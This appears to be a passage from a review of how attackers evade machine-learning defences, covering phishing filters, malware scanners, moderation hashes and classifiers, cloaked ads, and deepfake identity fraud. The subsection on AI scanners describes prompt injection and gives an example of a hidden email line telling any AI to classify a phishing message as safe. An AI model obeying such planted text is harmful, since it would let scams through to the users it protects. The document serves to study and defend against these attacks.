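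In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to sort. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The 100 pages that the researchers inspected for tricks came from the rest. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reprint the counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*:

| Apparent trick | Pages out of 100 |
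|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tricks. The tricks all exploit the detector's reliance on comparing a page's appearance with the real pages of well-known brands. It catches exact copies easily but has more trouble with distorted ones. Apruzzese and colleagues note that attackers have known these techniques for decades.

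The right evidence level for these pages is debatable. Yuan and colleagues call the 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning the detector let them through. The original team's slides label them "uncertain", so the experts may have blocked many of them in time. Neither source reports whether anyone typed in a password. Intent is also doubtful, since a blurred logo can come from careless copying. The 100 pages are best counted as probable attempts for which a commercial model gave a wrong or uncertain result.

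The 100 pages also provide little evidence about whether attackers used gradients, because analysts can't always recognise a computed change, as Apruzzese and colleagues concede. If they could, and if the pages were a random sample, finding no such changes would put the share of pages containing them below about 3%.

### Getting past the filter and fooling the victim

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a model. Yuan and colleagues tested whether the tricks that fool a model make a page easier for people to spot. They showed 15 screenshots to each of 470 people in the United States and asked which pages were genuine. One group saw ordinary phishing pages and recognised 51% of them. The other group saw a selection from the 100 evasive pages and recognised 63%.

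On these figures, evasion reduces the share of people fooled by about a quarter, from 49% to 37%. A phisher would still fool more people overall if evasion got at least a third more pages past the filter. The tradeoff may differ in practice, because the researchers had told participants to look for phishing, which most victims aren't doing. The two sets of pages also came from different sources, so the evasive ones may have been easier to spot for other reasons.

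Yuan and colleagues also made their own evasive pages. People caught 85% of those with added typing errors, but only 50% to 56% of those with extra images at the foot, a visible password or a new background. This was hardly more than for ordinary phishing pages. An attacker who knew which changes people overlook could therefore evade the detector and still fool almost as many people.

A stronger model may not help much. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of model on a public collection of 11,055 websites. The input to each model was 30 features of a site, such as the form of its links and the age of its domain, each rated as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The paper scored each change a phisher might make by how long it would take. A change that could be made within a day counted as one unit,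 and one that took weeks counted as four.

The four models classified between 93% and 97% of the sites correctly when nobody was trying to fool them. But for each model, disguising a detected phishing site took a median of two units of effort, enough to move one easily changed feature from suspicious to legitimate. In the disguises that took the least effort, more than 80% of the changes were to the same three features.

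The paper also proves that if a given share of sites can pass after one change at the lowest price, the cost of evasion for that share cannot exceed that price. This conclusion nearly restates the premise, so the experiment matters more. It suggests that a defender gains more from features that are slow to fake than from a more complex model. However, the experiment was done in a laboratory with assumed prices and an attacker who knows which features the detector uses.

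### Layered defences and a contest

Large platforms combine several defences. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a researcher from Facebook's parent company Meta, describe Facebook's spam defence as four layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the decision is delayed and draws on several layers, a spammer whose post disappears can't easily tell which part of the system caused the removal, or whether a model was involved. Only a small share of malicious actions gets through, and those take great effort.

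Gmail likewise combines a record of senders' reputations with several different classifiers. At an industry event that Facebook (2015) summarised, Jonathan Gross, who managed engineers working on spam at Facebook, said that changing the product often works better than a spam classifier. Facebook had made developer accounts scarce and required more verification, which raised the cost of each spam campaign.

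A 2021 contest gives a rare view of how skilled people attack a filter when they can choose their own methods. CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detector, describes it in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). Contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to get each past seven increasingly difficult models without changing how the page looked in a browser. They earned a point each time a page got past a model, and the number of queries settled ties.

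Four of the nine contestants scored the maximum of 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winner's 320 queries work out to fewer than five per point, and submitting a complete solution takes 70 queries. CUJO AI's testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about the system's internals. The contestant in last place sent 110,222 queries and scored 3 points.

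The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, encoded each phishing page as a block of characters that looked meaningless and mixed in Bible verses from Genesis, so that the mix of letters resembled ordinary text. A short script rebuilt the page in the visitor's browser. This method is close to a good-word attack. The contestant in third place searched a list of popular websites for one that passed all seven models, found Adobe's homepage, and hid the phishing page inside its code.

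According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winners and the third-placed contestant both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners used fewer queries, but that doesn't show their attack took less effort. They were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed contestant was the first, so they may have spent more time on it. The contest used artificial pages and models adapted for the occasion, so it shows what experts can do but isn't evidence that criminals have carried out such attacks.

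Researchers rarely measure that kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 conference papers. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, covering expenses only, and none counted the attacker's working time. They stress that each paper's findings remain significant, but object that the papers as a group study an attacker whose effort is measured in queries and who faces a single model, unlike someone trying to spam Facebook.

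### Why malware authors use packers

Evading a malware scanner has an extra constraint, because the altered file must still run. In 2019, researchers got malware past Cylance's antivirus model with a software version of the good-word attack, adding text from a video game to the file. The text never ran, so it couldn't break the program, but it led the model to classify the file as harmless.

That year other researchers got emails past Proofpoint's filter. The product wrote its scores into the header of each message, so the researchers could collect the scores, train a copy of the model on them and study the copy to learn what kind of email would pass. Both cases were demonstrations against commercial products, and no malicious use has been confirmed.

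Malware authors already had another way to evade scanners, called packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the original when the victim runs it. A scanner that examines the file on disk reads mostly scrambled data. Bursztein describes a black market with automated packers, some sold with a warranty that scanners won't detect the result, and services that test a file against all the antivirus products.

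The Cylance trick worked against one company's model until the company changed that model. Packing hides a file from both hand-written detection rules and learned models, and buyers don't need to understand either. It also suits sellers, because the same tool can disguise many customers' files. An attacker who can buy packing has little reason to study a neural network's weights.

Packing can resemble the computed attacks in research papers. An attacker who packs a file, tests it against the scanners and repacks it until none of them flags it is running a black-box search, and that search is computed if a program does the work. This exploits an adversarial weakness only if at least one of the scanners uses a learned model, and Bursztein's account doesn't distinguish those scanners from ones that match known patterns.

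Laboratory attacks have meanwhile continued to use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* used them to select which parts of an input to change, then tried many candidate changes at each step. Trying more candidates helped only up to a point, because the gradients had already identified the parts that mattered. Even a search without gradients is difficult against network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* points out that outsiders have no ordinary way to query these detectors, and describes simple changes made blindly as the most practical attack.

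### Text written for AI scanners

Some security tools now use a language model to read suspicious emails or program code and explain what they do. This exposes the tools to prompt injection. For example, a phishing email could include a hidden line stating that the company's security team has approved the message and that any AI system should classify it as safe. The recipient would see only a request to renew a password.

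Good words and hidden instructions are both meant for the filter rather than the reader. Each good word shifts the filter's score slightly, so a spammer can make up for weak words by adding more. A hidden instruction works only if the model follows it. If the model doesn't, the instruction may make the email easier to detect, because few legitimate emails contain instructions to a security scanner, and even an older word-based filter could learn to flag them.

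The failed malware prototype in MITRE's catalogue is an early example of an attack on AI analysis tools. Its author wrote the instruction to the tools in plain English and needed no access to any model's internals. To succeed, such an attack would also have to get past any other checks around the language model, as with Facebook's layers. The risk is greater where a company has replaced those checks with the model's verdict.

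## Content moderation on online platforms

Like spam filters, social platforms face people who try to evade detection, but they have to check images and video as well as text. Someone who uploads banned material usually has to get past two automatic checks. One compares the upload with files the platform has already banned. The other uses a classifier, a model that predicts whether files the platform hasn't seen before break its rules.

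### Matching known files

A perceptual hash turns a picture into a short string of digits and gives similar pictures similar strings, so it should still identify a picture after small edits. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are two widely used perceptual hashes.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) describe how Apple's version, NeuralHash, works in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. A neural network reduces the picture to 128 numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. Ninety-six fixed planes divide that space, and each sets one bit of the hash to 1 or 0 depending on which side the point is on. Similar pictures should give nearby points, which fall on the same side of most planes.

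A platform that uses such a hash has to decide how many differing bits still count as a match. Suppose it bans a propaganda poster and tolerates 10 differing bits out of 96. On the averages Struppek and colleagues measured, moderate compression changes about 2% of the bits, or about two, so the platform would still catch a compressed copy. Mirroring the poster changes 29%, or about 28 bits, so a mirrored copy would get through.

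Raising the limit to 28 bits would instead cause false matches. If the hashes of unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, two of them would differ by 28 bits or fewer about once in 37,000 comparisons. A photograph checked against a million banned files would then produce about 27 false matches, whereas with a limit of 10 bits it would almost never produce one. Real pictures are less random than this assumes. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) reports that people searching public image collections found different, unaltered pictures with the same NeuralHash value.

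The platform could instead add the mirrored poster's hash to its list, which works until someone edits the poster in another way. Researchers are also trying to strengthen the hashes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a way to do this without retraining the model, and checks that the change doesn't make unrelated images match.

### Judging new material

Simple edits can also mislead classifiers, which have no original to compare an image with. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested image-moderation services that Amazon, Google and OpenAI sell or give away to other companies. They took 1,000 pornographic images, kept those that each service flagged, and altered them with ordinary image-editing functions.

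Inverting the colours got 44% of the flagged images past Amazon's service, 8% past OpenAI's and 6% past Google's. Turning the images grey got no more than about 4% past any of the three. Adding scattered black and white dots got 30% to 46% through, while leaving the pictures fairly similar to the originals by a standard measure. None of these changes required gradients or knowledge of the models.

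Results also varied with the type of image. Inverting the colours got 35% of a broader set of sexual, violent and self-harm images past OpenAI's service, four times the rate for the pornographic set. OpenAI built that service on GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. Alecci and colleagues conclude that moving from specialised classifiers to general models doesn't by itself make moderation reliable.

Computed changes also work against commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used them to get explicit pictures past the safeguards of AI models in public use. All these tests are demonstrations on products, and a platform may have further checks behind the one that failed.

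### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, but by then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

Facebook hashed the original video so that it could block similar ones. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), a statement by one of the company's lawyers. The other 300,000 or so, about one in five, had already appeared on the site.

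Some of those 300,000 copies evaded detection by accident. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, a post by Facebook executive Rosen, attributes the copies that matching missed to two groups. A core group worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. A much broader group changed the video unintentionally, for example by filming a television with a phone. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants, but the post gives no figure for how many were deliberate.

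The deliberate edits count as a confirmed success because Facebook names them as a reason copies got through. Their number is unknown because the 300,000 include accidental changes and leave out any copies Facebook hadn't yet found. Facebook later put its total removals connected with the shootings at 4.5 million items, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

The first day's removals averaged nearly 1,900 per known variant, so most uploads were probably repeats. Once Facebook had the hash of a variant, it could block further copies, so getting past the block required a new edit. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which caught videos whose picture had changed too much for visual matching.

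Facebook's classifiers had also missed the live broadcast, which nobody had altered to evade detection. Rosen attributed that failure to a shortage of similar training videos, so it doesn't count as an exploited adversarial weakness.

### Advertising with altered images

Sellers of pornography, gambling and drugs have a commercial reason to get past moderation every day. The most thorough study of their images is by Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, who collected about four million pictures from two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. They found 4,353 explicit advertisements that someone had altered in ways that hid them from detectors. A single image could combine several alterations:

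| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the image | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

Of the images, 35.6% got past all four detectors the researchers tried, which included services from Google and Baidu. The study kept only images that at least one detector had missed, so this isn't the detectors' usual failure rate. The advertisements were live on the two platforms, so they were more than attempts, but the study doesn't establish what checks the platforms themselves had run.

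The researchers also looked for the near-invisible changes that gradient-based attacks produce, and found none. To check that their tool could find such changes, they made 200 altered images with a well-known gradient-based method, and the tool detected 196. This negative result is therefore much stronger than the one from the 100 phishing pages, where nobody had tested whether the analysts could recognise a computed change.

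Finding no computed adversarial images among 4,353 would put their share below 0.07% by the 3/n rule, but that rule assumes independent images, and these were far from independent. In one campaign, from April to July 2018, 1,238 of 1,325 images were versions of the same picture. The result also covers only two Chinese platforms in 2018. A smaller search of Twitter found six altered advertisements among 80,000 images. The researchers attribute the difference between Twitter and the Chinese platforms to China's stricter ban on pornography.

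### Coded words

The same advertisers disguised their text. Many wanted customers to contact them on QQ, a messaging service whose logo is a penguin, so they wrote "penguin" instead. For WeChat, some wrote the letter "v" and an emoji that together sound like its Chinese name. Others put the message inside a picture, where a text filter can't read it directly. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) examined 5,000 image messages from real users to learn how people do this, then used the patterns to test commercial moderation software.

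People also evade moderation in ordinary conversation. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents players on the games platform adapting their language to get around its chat filter. The filter replaces unsafe text with # signs, often masking only part of a message. This makes evasion easier because players can see which words the filter blocked.

Writers can disguise their language only so much, because readers still have to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) measured this with 700 examples of misinformation about COVID-19, disguised to five degrees. As the disguise grew heavier, seven language models detected the messages less often, but also understood the disguised terms less well. The study didn't test human readers, who may do better than a model with slang that their own group invented.

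Moderators can train filters to catch a code once they notice it, as they could with misspelt spam, but new codes are hard to find. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gave language models a few examples of illicit advertising in the prompt instead of training a classifier on fixed categories. Of the samples that this method flagged and existing detectors missed, 61.8% were real promotions, either borderline or heavily disguised.

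### Cloaked advertisements

A cloaked advertisement links to a web page that shows the platform's review system harmless content, such as a handbag shop, but shows a scam to users who click.

In cloaking, the advertiser shows the review system a harmless page, which the model may judge correctly. Even a model that resisted every altered image would therefore approve the advertisement. Cloaking is still exploitation in the broad sense, because the advertiser makes the review system as a whole err by choosing what it receives. The useful defence is to visit the page in a way the advertiser can't distinguish from a customer's visit. An advertiser might also plant a hidden instruction for an AI reviewer, but cloaking doesn't depend on how the reviewer reads the page.

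Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Vietnam-based advertiser over the practice in February 2026. According to the company, the advertisements offered large discounts on brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey. Buyers gave their credit card details, never received the goods and then found unauthorised recurring charges. If these allegations are right, the attack succeeded and cost people money, though Meta gave no total for the losses.

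How common cloaking is remains hard to establish. CMOtech UK, a trade publication, reports that it accounted for 78.2% of the advertiser suspensions at one advertising network, or 1,311 cases. The largest companies publish much bigger totals that don't separate it out:

- Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 8.3 billion advertisements blocked or removed, including 602 million linked to scams. It stopped over 99% of the total before anyone saw them, so up to 83 million may have appeared first.
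- Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to a company statement in KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*. An advertisement can reach many people before one of them reports it, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

Both totals include clumsy scams that weren't designed to fool a model and omit advertisements that the companies never caught. Outsiders can't easily supply the missing information, because Meta often deletes a scammer's whole page along with the advertisements and keeps no public archive of them, as the Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* points out.

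Some advertisers hide the offending material inside the advertisement itself. Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures* (2026), an investigation of unproven health products, collected 350,549 Facebook advertisements launched since 2023. As Facebook removed more of them, some advertisers began to put the product last in a series of up to ten pictures, after images of furniture or clothes. Others shrank it to a detail in a landscape or replaced letters with similar-looking characters. Reset Tech also saw advertisers vary their wording and images, apparently to find out what would pass review.

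The advertisements had a combined reach of almost 878 million in the EU. That is well above the EU's population, so it must count many people more than once. It also covers every advertisement collected, disguised or not, so it can't measure evasion.

Researchers and criminals have both applied the idea behind cloaking to single image files. One of the advertisements in *Stealthy Porn* was a picture that showed different content on a white background than on a black one, so what people saw depended on their browser. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) demonstrated a more advanced version, in which five commercial moderation services all analyzed a harmless picture, but a suitable screen would show an explicit one from the same file.

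### The NeuralHash collisions

The best-known computed attacks on moderation targeted a system that was not in operation. In 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to check photographs for known child abuse images before they were uploaded to iCloud. The check was to run on customers' devices, so outsiders could extract the model, and one of them published it that year, which allowed anyone to compute its gradients.

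Several people soon produced collisions, which are pairs of different pictures with the same hash. Struppek and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 ordinary photographs, with a collection of dog pictures standing in for the banned files. They altered about 91% of the photographs to have the same hash as a dog picture, usually with changes that were hard to see. With hashes from the real list, an attacker could use such collisions to get innocent people flagged or to overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms.

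The researchers also altered photographs to evade hash matching, and changed the hash of every photograph in about five steps on average. They counted a change of one bit as a success, though a platform that tolerates small differences would still match the photograph. But the attack also succeeded every time when they required half of the bits to change.

CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) reports that Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 after criticism over privacy. Apple had never launched the scanner, so no uploader could have used a collision or an evasion against it.

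There is also no known case of a real uploader using a computed attack against PhotoDNA, PDQ or another deployed hash. Such attacks may be harder against these hashes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against attackers who couldn't see the algorithms' internals. All three held up well when the attackers had a realistic number of queries and had to keep the picture close to the original. However, a successful evasion would look like any other upload, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

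### Why crude edits are enough

An uploader can usually tell quickly whether an edit worked by checking whether the post appears. Trying again takes little effort, and only some of the copies have to get through.

Suppose a platform has a 95% chance of stopping each altered copy of a picture, independently of the others. Someone who uploads 60 altered copies then has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. Uploading 60 identical copies would help little, since a hash that matches one will match the rest. This is a good reason to make many versions of one picture, as the campaign on Tieba did.

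A computed attack would mainly give these uploaders a cleaner picture, which few of them need. Someone spreading the Christchurch video can accept a crooked frame, and a pornographic advertisement still attracts customers when noise has been added. Near-invisible changes would matter more to someone whose product is the pictures, since customers might not pay for blurred ones.

Uploaders who keep retrying risk losing their accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that Yuan, Tang and colleagues had linked to altered advertisements. Spammers had hijacked many of these accounts from ordinary users, so losing one mattered little to them. But there is also a market for accounts that platforms trust. When Meta sued the cloaking advertiser, it had recently sent legal demands to eight former business partners over abusive services, which included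 renting out trusted accounts to help clients evade enforcement. Uploaders have more reason to prepare each image carefully when their accounts are expensive to replace.

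## Face and voice recognition

Many banks and government services ask new customers to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and a model checks whether the two faces match. This makes accounts harder to replace. Some telephone banks check callers' voices in a similar way. A spammer expects most messages to fail, but a fraudster who passes an identity check once can hold a bank account or a company in a stranger's name.

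### How a biometric check decides

A face-recognition model turns each picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Its developers train it so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people don't. Comparing two lists produces a similarity score, s, and the system accepts the applicant if s reaches a threshold, t. Two error rates describe how well this works:

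False accept rate = share of comparisons between different people in which s ≥ t

False reject rate = share of comparisons of a person with themselves in which s < t

Raising the threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more honest customers. Suppose a bank's match scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10. Honest customers average 0.70 against their own passports, and impostors who simply hold up a stranger's passport average 0.20. A threshold of 0.50 is two standard deviations below the honest customers' average, so the bank turns away 2.3% of them. It is three standard deviations above the impostors' average, so the bank lets in 0.13% of them.

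Fraudsters can improve on those odds by using software to give a selfie some of the passport holder's features. Suppose such selfies score 0.60 on average. Fraudsters might also submit a video made from a photograph of the passport holder, which scores as well as the holder would.

| Threshold | Honest customers rejected | Impostors accepted with their own face | Doctored selfies accepted | Videos of the real holder accepted |
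|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 16% | 0.003% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.00003% | 16% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would turn away another 136 of every 1,000 honest customers and stop about one more of every 1,000 ordinary impostors. Half the doctored selfies would still pass. No threshold can reject the videos without rejecting honest customers at the same rate.

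The false accept rate measures how often a system accepts an impostor who has one passport, chosen at random. Even when that rate is low, a fraudster with 500 stolen passports would have about an even chance of looking enough like at least one of the holders to pass at a threshold of 0.50, without altering any of the passports.

The similarity score can't show whether the face belongs to someone who is present, so most remote checks add a liveness test. The app may ask the user to blink, turn their head or read out a random phrase. It may also look for signs of a copy, such as the flatness of paper or the glow of a screen. The liveness test often uses another model with its own threshold and error rates.

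### Four ways past the check

In a presentation attack, the attacker presents a fake to the sensor, such as a printed photograph, a mask, or a recording played into a telephone. If the liveness test checks for signs of paper and screens, the attacker has to produce a fake without them.

In an injection attack, software on the attacker's phone bypasses the camera and gives the app a prepared video as if it were live. The video shows no screen glare or paper edges, because the attacker didn't hold a screen or photo up to the camera.

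Morphing blends two people's faces into one document photograph so that it matches both of them. In the fourth method, a person wears a computed pattern, for example on glasses frames. The face and the camera are both real, but the pattern makes the matching model give the face the wrong score.

Unlike a computed pattern, a stolen likeness can get past a recognition system without causing a model error in the narrow sense. If a fraudster injects a video of the real passport holder, the matching model correctly identifies the two faces as the same person's. The liveness test wrongly accepts the video as live, but a good enough video contains nothing that a live camera couldn't have recorded. As with cloaked advertisements, a better model wouldn't help, so the defence has to establish where the video came from.

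### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

The best-known criminal case is the Chinese tax fraud described in the review by Raff and colleagues. Lan Tianming (2021) gives the most detailed account in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, a report for the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph based on information from Shanghai prosecutors.

The group bought portraits and identity details for 30 yuan (about $4.60) a person. They used an app to animate each portrait so that the person appeared to nod, shake their head, blink and open their mouth. They ran the face check on a modified phone that kept its camera off and sent the video to the government's registration system. This let them register shell companies in other people's names. They also got past the face check in an app for managing electronic business licences, which let them act as a company's clerk and issue invoices for customers who wanted them.

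According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

Raff and colleagues write that the attackers billed the government and fraudulently obtained $77 million. But according to the accounts closer to the prosecutors, the group issued fake invoices with a face value of more than 500 million yuan (about $76 million) to clients, who could use them to claim expenses they had never had. If clients had used every invoice to reduce profits taxed at China's standard rate of 25%, the lost tax would have been about $19 million. Neither account states the actual loss or the group's income. The case is therefore a confirmed successful attack with a known volume of fraud, but the $77 million is not a measure of the harm.

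The modified phone was part of a wider trade. A suspect told Lan that the group had beaten face checks in payment, finance, security and government apps, charging 25 to 300 yuan a job. For 1,650 yuan (about $250), a seller in an online group offered a ready-made phone that would get past the face check in any app installed on it. A security company described employees who paid 30 yuan a month to have someone fake their attendance at work. In Guangzhou, people received prison sentences and fines for selling personal data for making fake face-check videos, according to BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users*.

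### Face swaps at banks and public services

Hong Kong police reported similar frauds in early 2024. They said that criminals had used eight lost identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and that deepfakes had fooled face recognition at least 20 times. A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording of a person made or altered with AI.

In May 2024 the Dutch finance minister told parliament that an incident reported in a newspaper, in which criminals copied people's faces to empty their bank accounts, had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Van Weyenberg, 2024). The following year a man in Amsterdam used doctored selfies to open dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks. This doesn't contradict the minister, since the man opened new accounts rather than emptying existing ones, but it shows that a lack of local cases can soon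 stop being reassuring.

The ABN AMRO fraud is unusually well documented because it went to trial. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports what prosecutors told the court. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a rental flat and sent a copy of their passport or identity card when asked. The man altered pictures of his own face to match the documents. Bank staff began to investigate after one application paired a woman's document with a selfie of a man.

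He told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had posed for photographs for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had controlled his computer remotely. Investigators had found several of the pictures on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

In June 2026 the Amsterdam court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. It also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), a summary by the Dutch news aggregator Drimble. The final count was 47 accounts, so the compensation comes to less than €300 per account. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that criminals used the accounts for other frauds, including one in which callers pose as a bank's helpdesk.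 The total harm was therefore probably greater than the compensation, and victims of those calls could have lost far more than the bank did.

Police arrested a second suspect, aged 38, on 28 October 2026 in what appears to be the same investigation. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that the bank went to the police in May 2025 and that the accounts had allegedly received criminal money.

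Patishman (2026) points out in *The ABN AMRO Bank Case* that such fraud is often simpler than creating a fully synthetic face, because the fraudster starts with a real document and a real selfie and changes the selfie just enough. Patishman works for a company that sells identity checks, but the court evidence fits this description.

A Spanish case from August 2026 is harder to grade. Police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which allow the holder to sign documents with legal effect. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he used face-changing software during live video checks and built a lighting rig to imitate the security features of real documents. The software failed briefly, exposing his own face on camera.

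The OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, treats the case as realised harm. The evidence shows 38 attempts but doesn't establish that the company issued any certificates, so it supports classifying the case only as an attempt. It also matters whether a model or an employee judged the video, because only a model can have an adversarial weakness.

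Much larger losses have come from impersonation aimed at people. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that fraudsters using AI impersonation took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram in October 2026. The fraudsters appear to have deceived people through messages without having to beat an automated identity check, so the loss doesn't belong in a count of exploited models. A table of "deepfake fraud" would still put it next to ABN AMRO's €13,000, where it would make up almost the entire total.

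### Growth figures from companies that sell protection

Statistics on deepfake fraud often come from companies that sell defences against it. Ventas de Seguridad's *Deepfake media attacks increased by 672% in 2023* (2024) repeats a figure from iProov, which sells face checks. The increase could mean a rise from 10 attacks to 77 or from 10,000 to 77,200. As with other company telemetry, part of the rise could come from a better detector or from new customers who are attacked more often.

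Such figures can seem more authoritative when others repeat them. Slides from Banco de España, Spain's central bank, list a 3,000% rise in fraud in 2023 and an average loss of $500,000 per incident, citing a security company's blog post. The average is also a poor measure of losses from attacks on identity checks if it includes cases like Fideuram, in which employees or customers were the targets.

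### Morphed passport photographs

Morphing works because many countries let applicants supply their own passport photograph. Suppose a wanted man has a friend with a clean record who looks a little like him. Software lines up the eyes, noses and mouths in their two portraits and averages the shapes and colours. The friend applies for a passport with the blended picture, which looks enough like him to satisfy a clerk. The passport is genuine and has a valid chip, so it passes checks for forgery. The wanted man then travels on it, and a border gate compares his face with a picture made partly from his own.

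In the bank example, a blended photograph that averaged 0.60 against both men would get each of them past a 0.50 threshold about 84% of the time. The matching model isn't badly wrong here either, since the photograph resembles both men.

In 2014, researchers at the University of Bologna described face morphing, an attack that combines two people's faces in one passport photograph. In 2018, the German activist group Peng! obtained an official passport with a photograph that combined a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The group did this as a demonstration to attract publicity, but Slovenian police later reported more than 40 criminal cases of face morphing.

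A morphed photograph in a genuine passport shows that somebody fooled a passport office, where staff may have made the decision without software. It is evidence that a model was exploited only if an automated gate or matching program then accepted the second person whose face was blended into the photograph. Border police who catch a traveller with such a passport at a staffed desk may never learn how many automated gates had already accepted it.

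Germany's remedy changes how passport photographs are submitted, without changing the face recognition model. Since May 2025, it has required digital photographs that come directly from a registered photographer or a camera in the passport office, so applicants have no chance to edit them.

### Cloned voices on the telephone

Like a face check, a voice check scores how closely a caller's speech matches an earlier recording and accepts the caller if the score passes a threshold. Cloning software can now produce new sentences in a person's voice from a short sample, and many people have already put such samples online.

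In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. A month later a journalist at Guardian Australia did the same with Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency. Cox also needed his date of birth, and the Guardian journalist needed his customer number, but neither is hard for a fraudster to obtain. Both cases are demonstrations on deployed products, because each journalist broke into his own account.

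The better-documented thefts deceived a human listener, so they aren't attacks on a model. In 2019, for example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000.

If criminals fooled an automated voice check, the fraud would be as hard to recognise as other successful evasions. When the customer complained, the bank might suspect them of lying or blame a relative. The few public cases are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens, especially at banks that rely on the voice check alone.

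### Printed glasses, a hat and a sound

Researchers have also defeated face and voice recognition with inputs computed to fool a particular model. In 2016 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University printed patterned glasses frames that made a model mistake the wearer for a chosen celebrity or colleague. The glasses worked in about 16% to 100% of video frames, depending on the wearer and the target. But the researchers knew the model's internals, had trained it to recognise a limited set of people, and filmed in a room with steady light.

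RealAI, a Chinese security company, applied the idea to commercial products. Lan reports that its researchers used a single photograph of each target to make glasses that unlocked 19 smartphones in 15 minutes. They also got past the face checks in more than ten finance and government apps. This result is much stronger than the one from 2016 because the phones and apps were in ordinary use, but it is still a product demonstration.

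The AdvHat patch is a printed sticker for the front of a hat, computed so that ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition model, fails to recognise the wearer. Raff and colleagues note that it worked much less well on other models, and that an operator could crop the sticker out of the picture. A guard might also notice the strange pattern on the wearer's forehead. Patterns that hide people from street cameras can attract attention in the same way.

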